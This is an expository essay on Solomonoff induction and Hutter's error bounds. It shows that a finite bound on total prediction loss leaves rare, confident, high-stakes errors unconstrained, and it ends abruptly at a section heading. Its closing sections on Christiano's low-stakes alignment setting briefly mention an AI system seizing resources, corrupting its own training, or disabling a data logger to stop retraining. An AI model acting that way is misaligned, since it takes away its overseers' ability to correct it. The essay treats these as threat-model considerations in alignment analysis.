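# Why bounded total prediction loss leaves rare high-stakes mistakes unconstrained

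## Predicting a sequence with many weighted hypotheses, and the bound on total error

A sequence predictor uses everything observed so far to assign a probability to each thing that could come next, such as a digit, a word, or a person's next action. For one broad class of these predictors, the total error over all time provably stays below a fixed number. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal induction, published the best-known version of this proof in 1978. The theorem limits the sum of the errors but not how they are distributed across predictions.

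Suppose a system predicts, once a second, what the operator of a chemical plant will do next. In about thirty-two years it makes a billion predictions, and practically all of them are right. But once, after a pressure reading that had never occurred before, it assigns 99.9% probability to the operator carrying on as usual, when the operator would have shut the line down. If a controller acts on the predictions, the line keeps running. Averaged over the billion predictions, the error is too small to notice. Whether a finite bound on total error rules out such a mistake depends on how the bound is derived, so we start with the proof.

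### Mixtures and the universal prior

A hypothesis, in this setting, is any complete rule that gives probabilities to sequences. A coin with a fixed bias is one, and so is a detailed simulation of the weather. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat "model", "environment" and "hypothesis" as words for the same thing. The true source, written μ, is the distribution that actually generates the data. Nobody making the predictions knows μ, so the predictor starts from a finite or countable list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, … and gives each a positive prior weight, with the weights adding up to one. The mixture predictor, written ξ, is the weighted average. For any finite sequence x,

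ξ(x) = w₁·μ₁(x) + w₂·μ₂(x) + …

One hypothesis on the list is true, and w without a subscript is its prior weight. After each symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to that symbol, then divides the results by their sum so that the weights again add up to one.

A mixture can predict a string of 0s and 1s by taking a weighted average of two hypotheses' probabilities, without deciding which hypothesis is right. Suppose the true hypothesis gives each symbol a 0.9 probability of being a 1 and starts with weight 0.2, while its rival gives a probability of 0.5 and starts with weight 0.8. The mixture's first probability for a 1 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If a 1 comes, the true hypothesis's weight rises to 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31, and the mixture's next probability for a 1 is 0.62. After ten symbols, nine of them 1s, the true hypothesis has a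 weight of about 0.91, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 0.86.

Solomonoff's proposal, from 1964, was to put every computable hypothesis on the list and to weight each one by the length of its program. Write K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on some fixed general-purpose computer. The universal prior gives μ a weight of about 2 to the minus K(μ), so every extra bit of program halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter also describe a second route to the same predictor: feed the computer coin flips as its program and take the probability that the output begins with x. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor. (Some programs stop, or run for ever without printing another symbol, so the raw probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, rescales them.)

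The list of hypotheses is long enough to include copies of people. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Solomonoff induction* notes that the mixture contains an exact copy of the reader, with a very low weight because the copy needs a very long program. The mixture also contains a copy of the plant operator, provided that some program could compute the probabilities of what the operator does.

### Log loss and KL divergence

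The theorem measures error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. The loss is one bit for a symbol given probability 1/2, 0.15 bits for one given 0.9, and almost ten bits for one given 0.001. The losses are added along the sequence, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses "regret" for the amount by which one predictor's total exceeds another's.

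In the two-hypothesis example, the mixture loses 6.87 bits over the ten symbols. A predictor that used the true source from the start would still have lost 4.69 bits, because the source is noisy. The mixture's regret relative to the true source is the difference, 2.18 bits.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected version of this for a single step. It is the extra log loss one should expect from predicting with ξ when the symbol comes from μ:

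KL = sum over the possible symbols a of μ(a) · ln( μ(a) / ξ(a) )

where both probabilities are conditional on everything seen so far. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the two distributions agree. At the first step of the example, with 0.9 under the truth and 0.58 under the mixture, it comes to 0.36 bits. Swap the roles of the two and the answer is 0.50 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order matters. The bound is about the first order, with the truth generating the data.

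### The proof

Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives a short proof of the bound for any finite or countable list of hypotheses and any finite set of symbols.

Start from the definition of ξ. It is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w·μ(x). Dropping all the others can only make the sum smaller, so

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w · μ(x₁…xₙ)

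for every sequence of every length. If the truth begins with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture always gives a sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the truth gives it. Divide and take logarithms:

ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ) ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first symbol, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss minus the truth's total log loss. Sterkenburg states the result in this form: the mixture's regret against any hypothesis on the list is at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. This bound holds for every sequence, without any averaging.

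Solomonoff's form takes one more step. Average both sides over the sequences that μ generates. The right-hand side is a constant and stays put. On the left, the average of each step's extra log loss is the expected KL divergence at that step (this is the chain rule for KL divergence), and so

expected KL at step 1 + expected KL at step 2 + … + expected KL at step n ≤ ln(1/w).

The right-hand side does not depend on the length n, so the same bound holds for any number of predictions and, in the limit, for infinitely many. For the universal prior, w is about 2^(−K(μ)), so the right-hand side becomes K(μ) ln 2 nats, or K(μ) bits, plus a constant that does not depend on μ.

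The mixture's total extra log loss is at most log(1/w). In the small example this bound is log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits, and the first ten symbols accounted for 2.18 of them. For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. Over a billion predictions, that averages to a millionth of a bit each, which is why the average looks perfect. But the loss need not be spread evenly. The proof works with the probability of the whole sequence and splits the result into steps only at the end, so it allows any distribution of the loss across steps that keeps the total within the bound.

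The expected form adds something to Sterkenburg's because its terms are KL divergences, which cannot be negative. A large divergence early on therefore permanently reduces the total left for later steps. On an actual sequence, the extra loss at a step can be negative, because the mixture sometimes gives the symbol that came up a higher probability than the true distribution did, so later steps can offset a large early loss.

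### Squared error and wrong guesses

Log loss does not directly measure how far off the probabilities are or how often the predictor will be wrong, but bounds on both follow from the same total.

For two symbols, let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the mixture's. A standard inequality says that 2(y − z)² is at most the KL divergence in nats. At the first step of the example, 2(y − z)² is 2 × 0.32² = 0.20 and the divergence is 0.25. Hutter extends this to larger alphabets, where the sum of the squared differences over the symbols is at most the KL divergence. Adding up over all steps gives a total expected squared error of at most ln(1/w). With two symbols and the universal prior, the sum of the (y − z)² terms stays below ½ ln 2 · K(μ), ignoring a constant. Solomonoff published this bound in 1978. For a 1,000-bit source, it is about 347.

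An infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one. People usually mean this result when they say that Solomonoff induction learns any computable pattern. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists other per-step measures for which a finite total gives the same conclusion, including the squared difference in expected loss between the two predictors, for losses between 0 and 1. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that bounds on totals "say nothing about the nth prediction itself", and none of these results gives a step by which the error must have become small.

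Suppose a predictor always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability, and each wrong guess counts as one error. The 1978 bound does not rule out infinitely many errors, even when the predictor's probabilities are only slightly off, so limiting them takes a separate argument. Hutter gives a case in which a predictor that uses μ errs at step n with probability about 1/n², while the mixture errs with probability about 1/n. The expected total number of errors is then finite for the predictor that uses μ and infinite for the mixture. The squared differences between these probabilities still have a finite sum, so the case satisfies Solomonoff's inequality.

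He closed the gap in 1999. Let E be the number of errors that the predictor with full knowledge of μ should expect over the first n steps, and H the total expected KL divergence over those steps, which is at most ln(1/w). Then

extra errors of the mixture ≤ H + √(4·E·H + H²).

If the source is deterministic (only one sequence is possible), then E is zero and the mixture makes at most 2 ln(1/w) wrong guesses in total. Counting the wrong guesses directly gives a slightly tighter bound. Each one means that the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of loss, so there can be at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses. For the 1,000-bit source, this bound is about 1,000, compared with 1,386 from Hutter's formula.

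The direct count cannot be improved in general. For example, 1,024 equally weighted sequences can begin with the 1,024 different strings of ten bits. Whatever a predictor guesses, one of those sequences has the opposite bit in each of the first ten places, so the predictor makes ten errors on it, which equals log₂ 1,024. Hutter gives the general form, in which some true source on the list leads to at least log₂ N errors, where N is the number of hypotheses.

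With a noisy source, the number of extra errors need not stay finite. If one guess in ten is wrong even with full knowledge of μ, a billion predictions will include 100 million unavoidable errors. For the 1,000-bit source, the formula allows the mixture about 527,000 more. This allowed excess grows with the square root of E, so its share of all errors goes to zero.

Hutter illustrates the result with a gambling game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black and two white faces and the other with the colours reversed, and picks between them by some deterministic rule. A bet costs $3 and a correct guess pays $5. Somebody who knew the rule would guess wrong a third of the time and clear 33 cents a round on average. The mixture has to learn the rule from the throws, and Hutter's bound puts it in profit after at most 330 ln 2 · K(μ) rounds, plus a constant. That is about 4,600 rounds for a rule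 of 20 bits. Every round of this game carries the same stake, so it makes no difference to the winnings which rounds the extra errors land on. (He has also extended the count to other losses, as long as they have a fixed maximum.)

In *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2000) credits the universal prior to Solomonoff's 1964 work and the bounds on total KL divergence and total squared error to Solomonoff's 1978 paper. The bounds on the number of errors are Hutter's own, from 1999, and at first covered only binary sequences and Solomonoff's prior. His later paper on nonbinary sequences extended both kinds of bound to any countable list of hypotheses with any positive weights. This generality is useful here because the distribution of errors over time doesn't depend on the universal prior. A mixture over twelve weather models has the same kind of bound on total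 error, which also doesn't limit when the errors occur.

### What the proof assumes

Realizability is the assumption that the true source is on the list. If the source is missing, its weight is zero and ln(1/w) is infinite. For the universal prior, realizability means that some computable distribution generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a very weak assumption. Sterkenburg is less comfortable with it because it is still an assumption about the world, close to the thesis that nature is computable, and he finds it hard to evaluate.

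For predictors that anybody can build, I would not be needed to settle that dispute, because the list has to be much shorter anyway.

 

Sterkenburg gives the reason, using an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing, as the next bit, one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, and the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. So no computable predictor has a finite bound for all computable sources. A working system has to use a narrower list of hypotheses, which may not include the true one. The regret form of the bound still holds. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of each listed hypothesis by no more than that hypothesis's budget. If the best hypothesis on the list predicts poorly,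 the bound guarantees only that the mixture won't do much worse.

The proof also assumes that the predictor receives the true next symbol after every prediction. Each conditional probability in the product depends on all the earlier symbols, and Bayes' rule can lower the weight of a wrong hypothesis only after the true symbol arrives. In the chemical plant, the predictor must therefore learn what the operator did each time. If the controller acts in the operator's place and nobody records what the operator would have done, a bad hypothesis keeps its weight and can cause the same damage again. Hutter mentions delayed feedback as a possible extension. He also assumes that the predictor's outputs do not influence the data, but a controller in a real plant would influence them.

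### A budget that nobody can read

Anyone who knew which hypothesis was true could calculate the remaining budget from that hypothesis's current weight. By Bayes' rule, this weight is w·μ(x)/ξ(x), where x is the data so far. Taking logarithms, the original budget minus the regret so far equals the logarithm of one over the current weight. In the example, the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.91 after ten symbols, so 0.14 bits remain of the original 2.32, after a regret of 2.18. But the predictor is used because nobody knows which hypothesis is true, and the remaining budget would be much larger if the truth were one of the hypotheses that still have a tiny weight.

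The universal prior makes this worse because no algorithm can compute K(μ), even given μ. A search through programs can lower the estimate by finding shorter ones, but it cannot establish in general that it has found the shortest. K(μ) also depends on the choice of general-purpose computer. For any two fixed computers, the difference stays below a constant, but Sterkenburg points out that, for a given sequence, a suitable choice of computer can make the difference arbitrarily large.

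Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the errors still to come after the predictor has seen n symbols. It replaces K(μ) with K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that computes μ given the data so far, plus the small term K(n). Their example is a source that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture. The picture takes about a million bits to describe, so the original bound is about a million bits. After one showing, a very short program can compute μ by repeating the picture already in the data, so the bound on future error falls to almost nothing.

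K(μ|x) falls well below K(μ) only if the future resembles the past. If the source is going to switch to something that the data so far do not help to describe, K(μ|x) stays almost as large as K(μ), however long and accurate the record of predictions. A source that will switch and one that won't can produce identical data up to the switch.

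## How a large error can cost almost nothing in total loss

Put two such sources on the list. One is the truth: at some step T the pressure in the plant reaches a level that it has never reached before, and the operator is certain to shut the line down. The other is a rival hypothesis that gives the same probabilities as the truth at every step before T, but at T gives a probability of one to the operator carrying on. Suppose that the rival starts with 1,000 times the prior weight of the truth, and that the list holds nothing else. (The numbers in this and the later examples are illustrations, picked to keep the arithmetic easy.)

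Bayes' rule changes the ratio of the two weights as follows:

new ratio (truth : rival) = prior ratio × μ(data) / rival(data)

Before T the last factor is exactly one, because both hypotheses have given the same probability to every observation so far. The ratio therefore stays at its initial 1 to 1,000, even after a billion observations. This holds for noisy data too. When a symbol appears that both hypotheses gave probability 0.9, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 0.9, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

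At T the mixture therefore gives the shutdown a probability of 1/1001. The operator shuts the line down, and the mixture loses log₂ 1001, or about 9.97 bits. The truth loses nothing at that step, so all of this loss is regret. The rival's weight then drops to zero, and the mixture agrees with the truth after T. Because the truth had a prior weight of 1/1001, the mixture's total error budget was also log₂ 1001 bits, and this one prediction used it up.

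A billion good predictions are evidence against hypotheses other than the truth and its rival. Suppose that the truth starts with a weight of 0.00001 and the rival with 0.01, and that the first few thousand observations refute the hypotheses that hold the remaining 0.98999. The truth then has a weight of 1/1001 and the rival 1000/1001. Both weights have grown by the same factor of about 100, so the record is good evidence that one of the two is right, but no evidence about step T.

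Under the universal prior, a rival needs a program only ten bits shorter to have 1,000 times the weight, and leaving an exception out of a program makes it shorter. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the example of a source that prints l zeros and then ones forever. A program that prints only zeros fits the first l symbols just as well, and it doesn't need to specify l. When the first 1 arrives, the universal predictor loses about K(l) bits, where K(l) is the length of the shortest program that prints l. For most nine-digit numbers that is around 30 bits, so (ignoring constants) the predictor had given the change a probability of about one in a billion.

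A rival that gives the true act a small probability can do more damage than one that gives it zero. Suppose that at T the rival gives the shutdown 1%. The mixture then gives the shutdown 11/1001, or 1.1%, and loses 6.5 bits, but the rival still has ten times the weight of the truth. If the rival deviates in the same way a second time, the mixture gives the true act 10% and loses 3.3 bits. By the third time, the truth has ten times the rival's weight and the loss is 0.14 bits. The total is almost the same 9.97 bits as when the rival gives the shutdown zero, but the mixture has made two confident mistakes instead of one.

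### Average loss and total loss

Ten bits spread over a billion predictions average 0.00000001 bits each, which is too little to detect in the measured total loss on a noisy source. The source in the earlier example produces a 1 with probability 0.9. Even a predictor that knows this probability loses about 469 million bits over a billion symbols, and chance alone shifts that total by about 30,000 bits in either direction (one standard deviation). Checking the losses one by one might reveal the bad step, but only after it had happened.

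A bound on the total extra loss is much stronger than a small average. An average extra loss of 0.00001 bits adds up to 10,000 bits over a billion predictions, and the total keeps growing as more predictions are made. The theorem's bound on the total does not grow, so the permitted average halves whenever the number of predictions doubles.

The same total loss can come from very different histories. A thousand bits over a billion predictions could be a millionth of a bit on every prediction, which is negligible, or ten bits on each of a hundred predictions with perfect agreement on the rest. The average loss per prediction is also the same in both cases.

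### Situations that hardly ever arise

The expected form of the bound averages over all the sequences that the source might produce, so it weights each situation by the probability that the source gets there. If the source reaches a situation with probability δ, and the divergence there is D bits, then

expected cost = δ × D.

Suppose the strange pressure reading has a one-in-a-million chance of ever appearing during the plant's life. A rival makes the same predictions as the truth about the reading and everything else, except for what the operator does after the reading. If the rival has about a million times the weight of the truth, D is 20 bits, which means the mixture gives the operator's actual response a probability of about one in a million. The expected loss is 0.000001 × 20 = 0.00002 bits. The same rival could be wrong about many rare situations at once, because none of its errors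 adds any loss until one of those situations arises.

If the reading instead has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each prediction, it occurs about a thousand times in a billion predictions. The first occurrence adds 20 bits of loss and refutes the rival, so later ones add none. Before that first occurrence, the expected loss is 0.00002 bits at every prediction, but an actual run has a single loss of 20 bits. A smooth curve of expected loss can therefore describe runs in which the loss comes all at once.

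In a rare situation, a single error can be larger than the original budget for total expected loss. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that the universal predictor can predict very badly after a past that is not typical of the source, because such pasts are improbable and so add little to the expected loss. Suppose the true hypothesis and a rival hypothesis start with equal weights, which makes the budget one bit. At the first step, the true hypothesis gives an odd reading a probability of one in a million, and the rival gives it a probability of one. If the reading appears, Bayes' rule cuts the true hypothesis's weight to about one in a million. If the rival is then wrong about the operator's response, the mixture loses almost 20 bits on that prediction.

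The bound still holds on this unlucky sequence, since the total regret is exactly one bit. The mixture had given the reading a probability of about a half, while the true distribution gave it one in a million, so the mixture gained 19 bits relative to the true distribution just before it lost 20. Gains like this can offset a large error later.

Some histories have zero probability under the true source. If the operator always vents the line before the pressure reaches 90 bar, a history with a reading of 95 bar adds nothing to the expected loss, whatever the mixture predicts there. The true source doesn't determine a prediction there either, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is zero divided by zero, and the usual definition lets it take any value. If such a history occurred anyway, perhaps because someone else was at the controls, Bayes' rule would reduce the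 true source's weight to zero, and the prediction would depend only on the hypotheses that gave the history positive probability.

The bound still holds when the kind of input changes. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives it for a predictor that labels inputs, such as photographs, without assuming anything about how the inputs are selected. It therefore covers a classifier that learns from animals photographed outdoors and then has to label animals photographed indoors, but it limits only the combined expected extra loss over both periods. If the bound is 1,000 bits and the outdoor photographs account for 200, up to 800 bits can still come from the indoor ones.

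Bushnaq compares this with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks. Its central quantity measures how many settings of a network's parameters come close to the truth on average over the training inputs. An input that appears once in a million hardly affects this average, so a setting can be badly wrong on it and still count as close. To get a bound that still holds when the inputs change, Bushnaq counts only the settings that stay within a tolerance ε of a reference network on every possible input. Fewer settings qualify, so the bound is larger.

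### Acts that the source never performs

Suppose that there is one valve the operator never opens, because it vents onto a walkway. The truth gives this act a probability of zero at every step, and the mixture gives it p. Since the act never occurs in the data, no step ever charges the mixture for it directly. The mixture loses only because p had to come from somewhere, and so the acts that the operator does perform get less than their true probability. If each of them gives up the same fraction, each keeps 1 − p of its true probability, and the cost of that step is

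−log₂(1 − p) bits.

No other way of finding p has a lower expected loss. The loss is one bit for p = 0.5 and 0.0145 bits for p = 0.01.

Now let a second system draw one act at random from the mixture's probabilities at each step and write it down, while the operator goes on running the plant. How often should we expect it to write down the valve? The expected number is the sum of the p's. Because p is never more than −ln(1 − p), this sum is at most the error budget in nats, or 693 for a 1,000-bit source. Rathmanner and Hutter state the inequality for deterministic sources, and the same step covers a noisy source that never performs the act. (Getting from this sum to the chance that a disaster happens at all takes a further argument.)

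| Probability p on the valve | Cost per step (bits) | Steps that 1,000 bits cover | Expected number of times it is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0145 | 69,000 | 690 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000144 | 693 million | 693 |

The same total loss allows more mistakes when the predictor gives a mistake a low probability at each step. Each expected mistake adds about ten bits of loss when that probability is 0.999, but 1.44 bits when it is one in a million. At one in a million, no single prediction looks wrong by any ordinary standard.

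A mixture can reach these limits. For example, one hypothesis could have 1% of the weight, predict that the operator will open the valve at the first step, and otherwise match the truth. A second could have 1% of the remaining weight and do the same for the second step, and so on for about 69,000 steps. This leaves the truth with an initial weight of 2 to the minus 1,000. At each step, the hypothesis that predicts the opening has 1% of the surviving weight. The operator doesn't open the valve, and Bayes' rule removes only that hypothesis.

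These errors can add little to the total loss because of the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. In the theorem's order, the true probability μ(a) multiplies the term for each act a, so an act with μ(a) = 0 contributes nothing, however much probability the mixture gives it. In the reverse order, the valve's term would be p · log₂(p / 0), which is infinite for any positive p. A finite total would then mean that the mixture never gave any probability to an act that the source never performs.

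The contrast is milder when the true probability is tiny but not zero. Suppose the operator opens the valve with a probability of one in a billion and the mixture assigns that 1%. The divergence is still 0.0145 bits in the theorem's order, and 0.22 bits in the other order, about fifteen times as much. If instead the operator opens the valve 1% of the time and the mixture assigns that one in a billion, the divergence in the theorem's order is 0.22 bits. So the bound is much tighter on giving too little probability to something the source does than on giving too much to something it almost never does.

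The proof can't bound the reverse divergence, because it relies on ξ(x) being at least w · μ(x) for every sequence x. Bounding the reverse divergence in the same way would require ξ(x) to be at most some fixed multiple of μ(x). No such multiple exists if any hypothesis on the list allows a sequence that the truth rules out.

### Counting the confident errors

With a deterministic source, every bit of log loss is regret, and no later gain can offset it. The earlier count of wrong guesses then extends to guesses of any confidence. A prediction that gives the true symbol less than a probability q loses more than log₂(1/q) bits, so there can be at most

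K(μ) / log₂(1/q)

of them, up to a constant. For a 1,000-bit source, the limit falls from 1,000 predictions that give the truth less than one half to 301 that give it less than a tenth, 100 less than a thousandth, and 50 less than a millionth.

The count depends on averaging over the whole list. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* states that "every error at least halves" the mixture's probability for the sequence so far. A predictor that follows whichever hypothesis currently has the most weight may remove just one hypothesis with each error. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, it could make 1,023 errors, while the mixture makes at most ten. Michael Cohen says in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post on imitating a person's actions, that the error bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w for a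 full mixture and with 1/w for the single best hypothesis.

None of this fixes the times of the errors. Pick any 100 steps out of the billion. Give 99.9% of the weight to a rival that is wrong at the first of them and right everywhere else, 99.9% of the remainder to a rival that is wrong at the second, and so on. After 100 rivals, the truth has a prior weight of about 2 to the minus 997. This mixture makes 100 errors, each with 99.9% confidence, at exactly the steps we picked, and it agrees with the truth on all the others. It satisfies the same bound as a mixture that gets all its errors over with on the first day. (Whether anything would pick the steps for their consequences is a separate matter.)

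### Finite, few, early and harmless

The bound guarantees that the errors are finite in total, and few when K(μ) is small, but not that they come early or are harmless.

The finite bound on total extra loss depends on having a countable list of hypotheses. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also treats families with continuous parameters, such as coins with any bias between 0 and 1. In such a family, no single bias has positive weight, and the total extra loss grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of predictions. After a billion predictions, the growing part of the bound is about 13.6 bits per parameter. Bushnaq's bound for neural networks also grows, because it adds the tolerance ε for every prediction.

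Whether the errors are few depends on how complicated the source is, and a person is far more complicated than the thousand-bit example. In the same discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that the correct model of a human demonstrator has a prior weight below 2 to the minus 10¹⁴. An error budget of 10¹⁴ bits would permit a wrong guess every second for about three million years, so it would place no limit on errors in the plant's billion predictions. Christiano adds that one would want to condition on known facts first, to raise that weight.

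When K(μ) is small, the errors are few on nearly every run, not just on average. Hutter measures the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the true probabilities and the mixture's. The chance that the total over all steps exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). For the 1,000-bit source and c = 10, the squared distance exceeds 0.5 on no more than about 1,400 steps in at least 99.3% of runs. (If the true probability of a symbol is 1, a squared distance of 0.5 means the mixture gives it 56%.) The bound limits the number of such steps, but they could be any of the billion.

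For some simple lists of hypotheses, the errors do come early. When every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, Hutter's bound on the expected error at step n shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A coin with the wrong bias is wrong on every toss, so the data count against it from the start. No hypothesis in the list can match the truth for a billion tosses and then deviate.

For the universal predictor, Hutter offers what he describes as essentially the only bound on a single step that he was able to derive. On a computable sequence, the probability given to a wrong symbol at step n is at most about

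2^(2·Km − K(n)),

where Km is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence so far. For a sequence of nothing but ones, Km is a small constant and the bound is useful. For a sequence that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it stays above one, and so excludes nothing, until K(n) passes 2,000 bits. Among step numbers up to a billion, K(n) reaches only a few dozen.

The error doesn't even shrink steadily. On the sequence of all ones, the probability of a zero is about 2^(−K(n)), so it is higher at step numbers that have short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the universal predictor gives a zero more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are very small. They also describe the convergence as rapid, meaning that the probability of a wrong symbol is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t, but this result applies only in the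 limit. Giving the wrong symbol a probability of exactly 1/t at every step from the second to the billionth would add only 30 bits to the total loss, so a bound of 1,000 bits doesn't guarantee even this rate over the life of the plant.

Log loss doesn't measure harm. A ten-bit loss counts the same whether the prediction concerned a tea break or an explosion. One could include the stakes in the loss instead. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, missing a cancer carries a loss of 1 and treating a healthy patient a loss of 0.01, so the best decision is to treat whenever the chance of cancer is above about 1%. A controller with the same losses would shut down the line whenever the mixture gave a shutdown a probability above 1%. This sensible precaution protects against many moderate errors, but the late-deviating rival leaves the shutdown with a probability of only 0.1%, so the line keeps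 running.

Hutter's bound for decisions covers any loss of this kind, provided that the worst outcome counts as 1. If someone who knew the true source would suffer no loss, the earlier limit of 1,386 wrong guesses for the 1,000-bit source becomes a limit of 1,386 on the total expected loss. If the worst outcome is an explosion, the bound limits the total expected loss to the equivalent of 1,386 explosions.

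## The view that the bound is enough when no single decision matters much

If a wrong guess can waste at most a cent's worth of steam, 1,386 wrong guesses cost at most $13.86 over the life of the plant, and few plant managers would object to that. The same theorem would permit 1,386 explosions if each wrong guess could cause one. But when every decision is small, a limit on the total harm is enough, because it makes no difference which decisions the errors fall on.

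### How the stakes enter the bound

*General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) extends the count of wrong guesses to a system that compares its possible acts by their expected losses, as in the cancer example. The losses can differ from step to step, as long as the system knows them in advance and they stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. The acts must also not affect the sequence, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

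Set the minimum to zero and call the maximum R. Let L be the total loss that somebody who knew the true source should expect, and let H again be the total expected KL divergence, which is at most ln(1/w). Then

extra loss of the mixture ≤ R·H + √(4·L·R·H + R²·H²).

Hutter derives this from the bound for losses between 0 and 1. Dividing every loss by R doesn't change which act has the lowest expected loss, so the system behaves as before. H stays the same too, because it doesn't depend on the losses. That bound therefore applies to the divided losses, and multiplying it by R gives the bound for the original ones. If all the losses grow by a factor of a million, so does the bound. For the 1,000-bit source and an informed predictor that loses nothing, the bound is 2·R·H, which is $13.86 when R is one cent and $13.86 million when R is $10,000.

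A single expensive decision raises R for the whole run. Suppose one decision in the plant's life can cost $10,000 and every other one a cent. We can improve on the $13.86 million bound by setting the expensive decision's loss to zero, as Hutter does for steps on which nobody makes a prediction, and counting that decision separately. The cheap decisions then cost at most $13.86 extra, and the expensive one at most $10,000, but that second limit comes from our assumption about the decision, not from the theorem.

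Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also bounds the extra loss at a single step by R·√(2d), where d is the KL divergence at that step in nats. Once d reaches half a nat, the bound is at least R and no longer rules out any loss. The 1,000-bit source's budget allows 1,386 steps with that much divergence.

The single-step bound is much more useful for many small decisions. Because of the square root, its sum over T steps is largest when every step has the same divergence, H/T, so the total extra loss is at most R·√(2·H·T), even for a noisy source. With a cent at stake on each of a billion decisions, the extra loss is at most about $11,800 out of $10 million. This limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the total at stake as decisions are added.

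Larger stakes also mean a longer wait for profit. Hutter shows that in a game of repeated bets, the mixture is in profit, on average, once the number of rounds exceeds (2R/p)²·ln(1/w), where p is the average profit per round of somebody who knows the true source and R is the gap between the best and worst results of a round. For the 1,000-bit source with p = $1, about 277,000 rounds are enough if R is $10, which is a little over three days at one round a second. If R is $1,000, the threshold rises to 2.8 billion rounds, or 88 years. Hutter's rough explanation is that a small average profit is hard to detect when results vary a lot from round to round.

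### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Most uses of an AI system violate Hutter's condition that actions do not affect the sequence. In 2021 Christiano proposed a setting that does not require this condition. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Among other things, this means that no AI system can seize resources or corrupt its own training before retraining changes its behaviour.

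The formal version compares the system with an aligned one, meaning a system of similar ability that does what its operators want. It uses these quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- U_t(y) is the expected utility, a measure of how good the outcome is, if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in U_t between two outputs, and so the most that one decision can cost.
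- k is the delay before retraining. By step t + k, the developers have trained the system on all the data up to step t.

The target is a total utility that falls short of the aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T, where ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining can correct it.

Each act changes the situation that the next one has to deal with, so it isn't obvious that we can simply add up the costs of single decisions. The definition of U_t makes this possible. Write y_t for what the system does at step t and y*_t for what the aligned system would do there. U₁(y₁) is the value of doing y₁ and then behaving well from step 2 onwards. That is the same thing as U₂(y*₂), the value of behaving well at step 2 and ever after. So in the sum

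[U₁(y*₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(y*₂) − U₂(y₂)] + … + [U_T(y*_T) − U_T(y_T)]

each subtracted term cancels the term that comes after it, and only U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) remains. This is the value of behaving well throughout minus the value of what the system actually did, which is the regret. If the aligned system would have earned 100, and the actual one throws away 2 at step 1, nothing at step 2 and 5 at step 3, the value falls from 100 to 98, stays there, and then falls to 93. The regret is 7.

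The harm counted for a decision in this sum includes its later consequences. If opening a valve does no damage today but ruins a tank within a year, the full loss of the tank counts at the step when the controller opens the valve. Disabling the data logger is a harder case. U_t assumes good behaviour at all later steps, so disabling the logger may look minor in terms of ρ, but it stops the retraining, and without retraining k has no limit.

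A learner that keeps its regret low over a sequence of separate decisions therefore also keeps the total harm low. Christiano's candidate is stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little in whatever direction lowers the loss. If the loss is convex and the aligned model is a fixed one, its regret is O(ρk√T). (A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, as a function of the parameters, with no separate valleys to get stuck in.)

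### Why retraining copes with new situations

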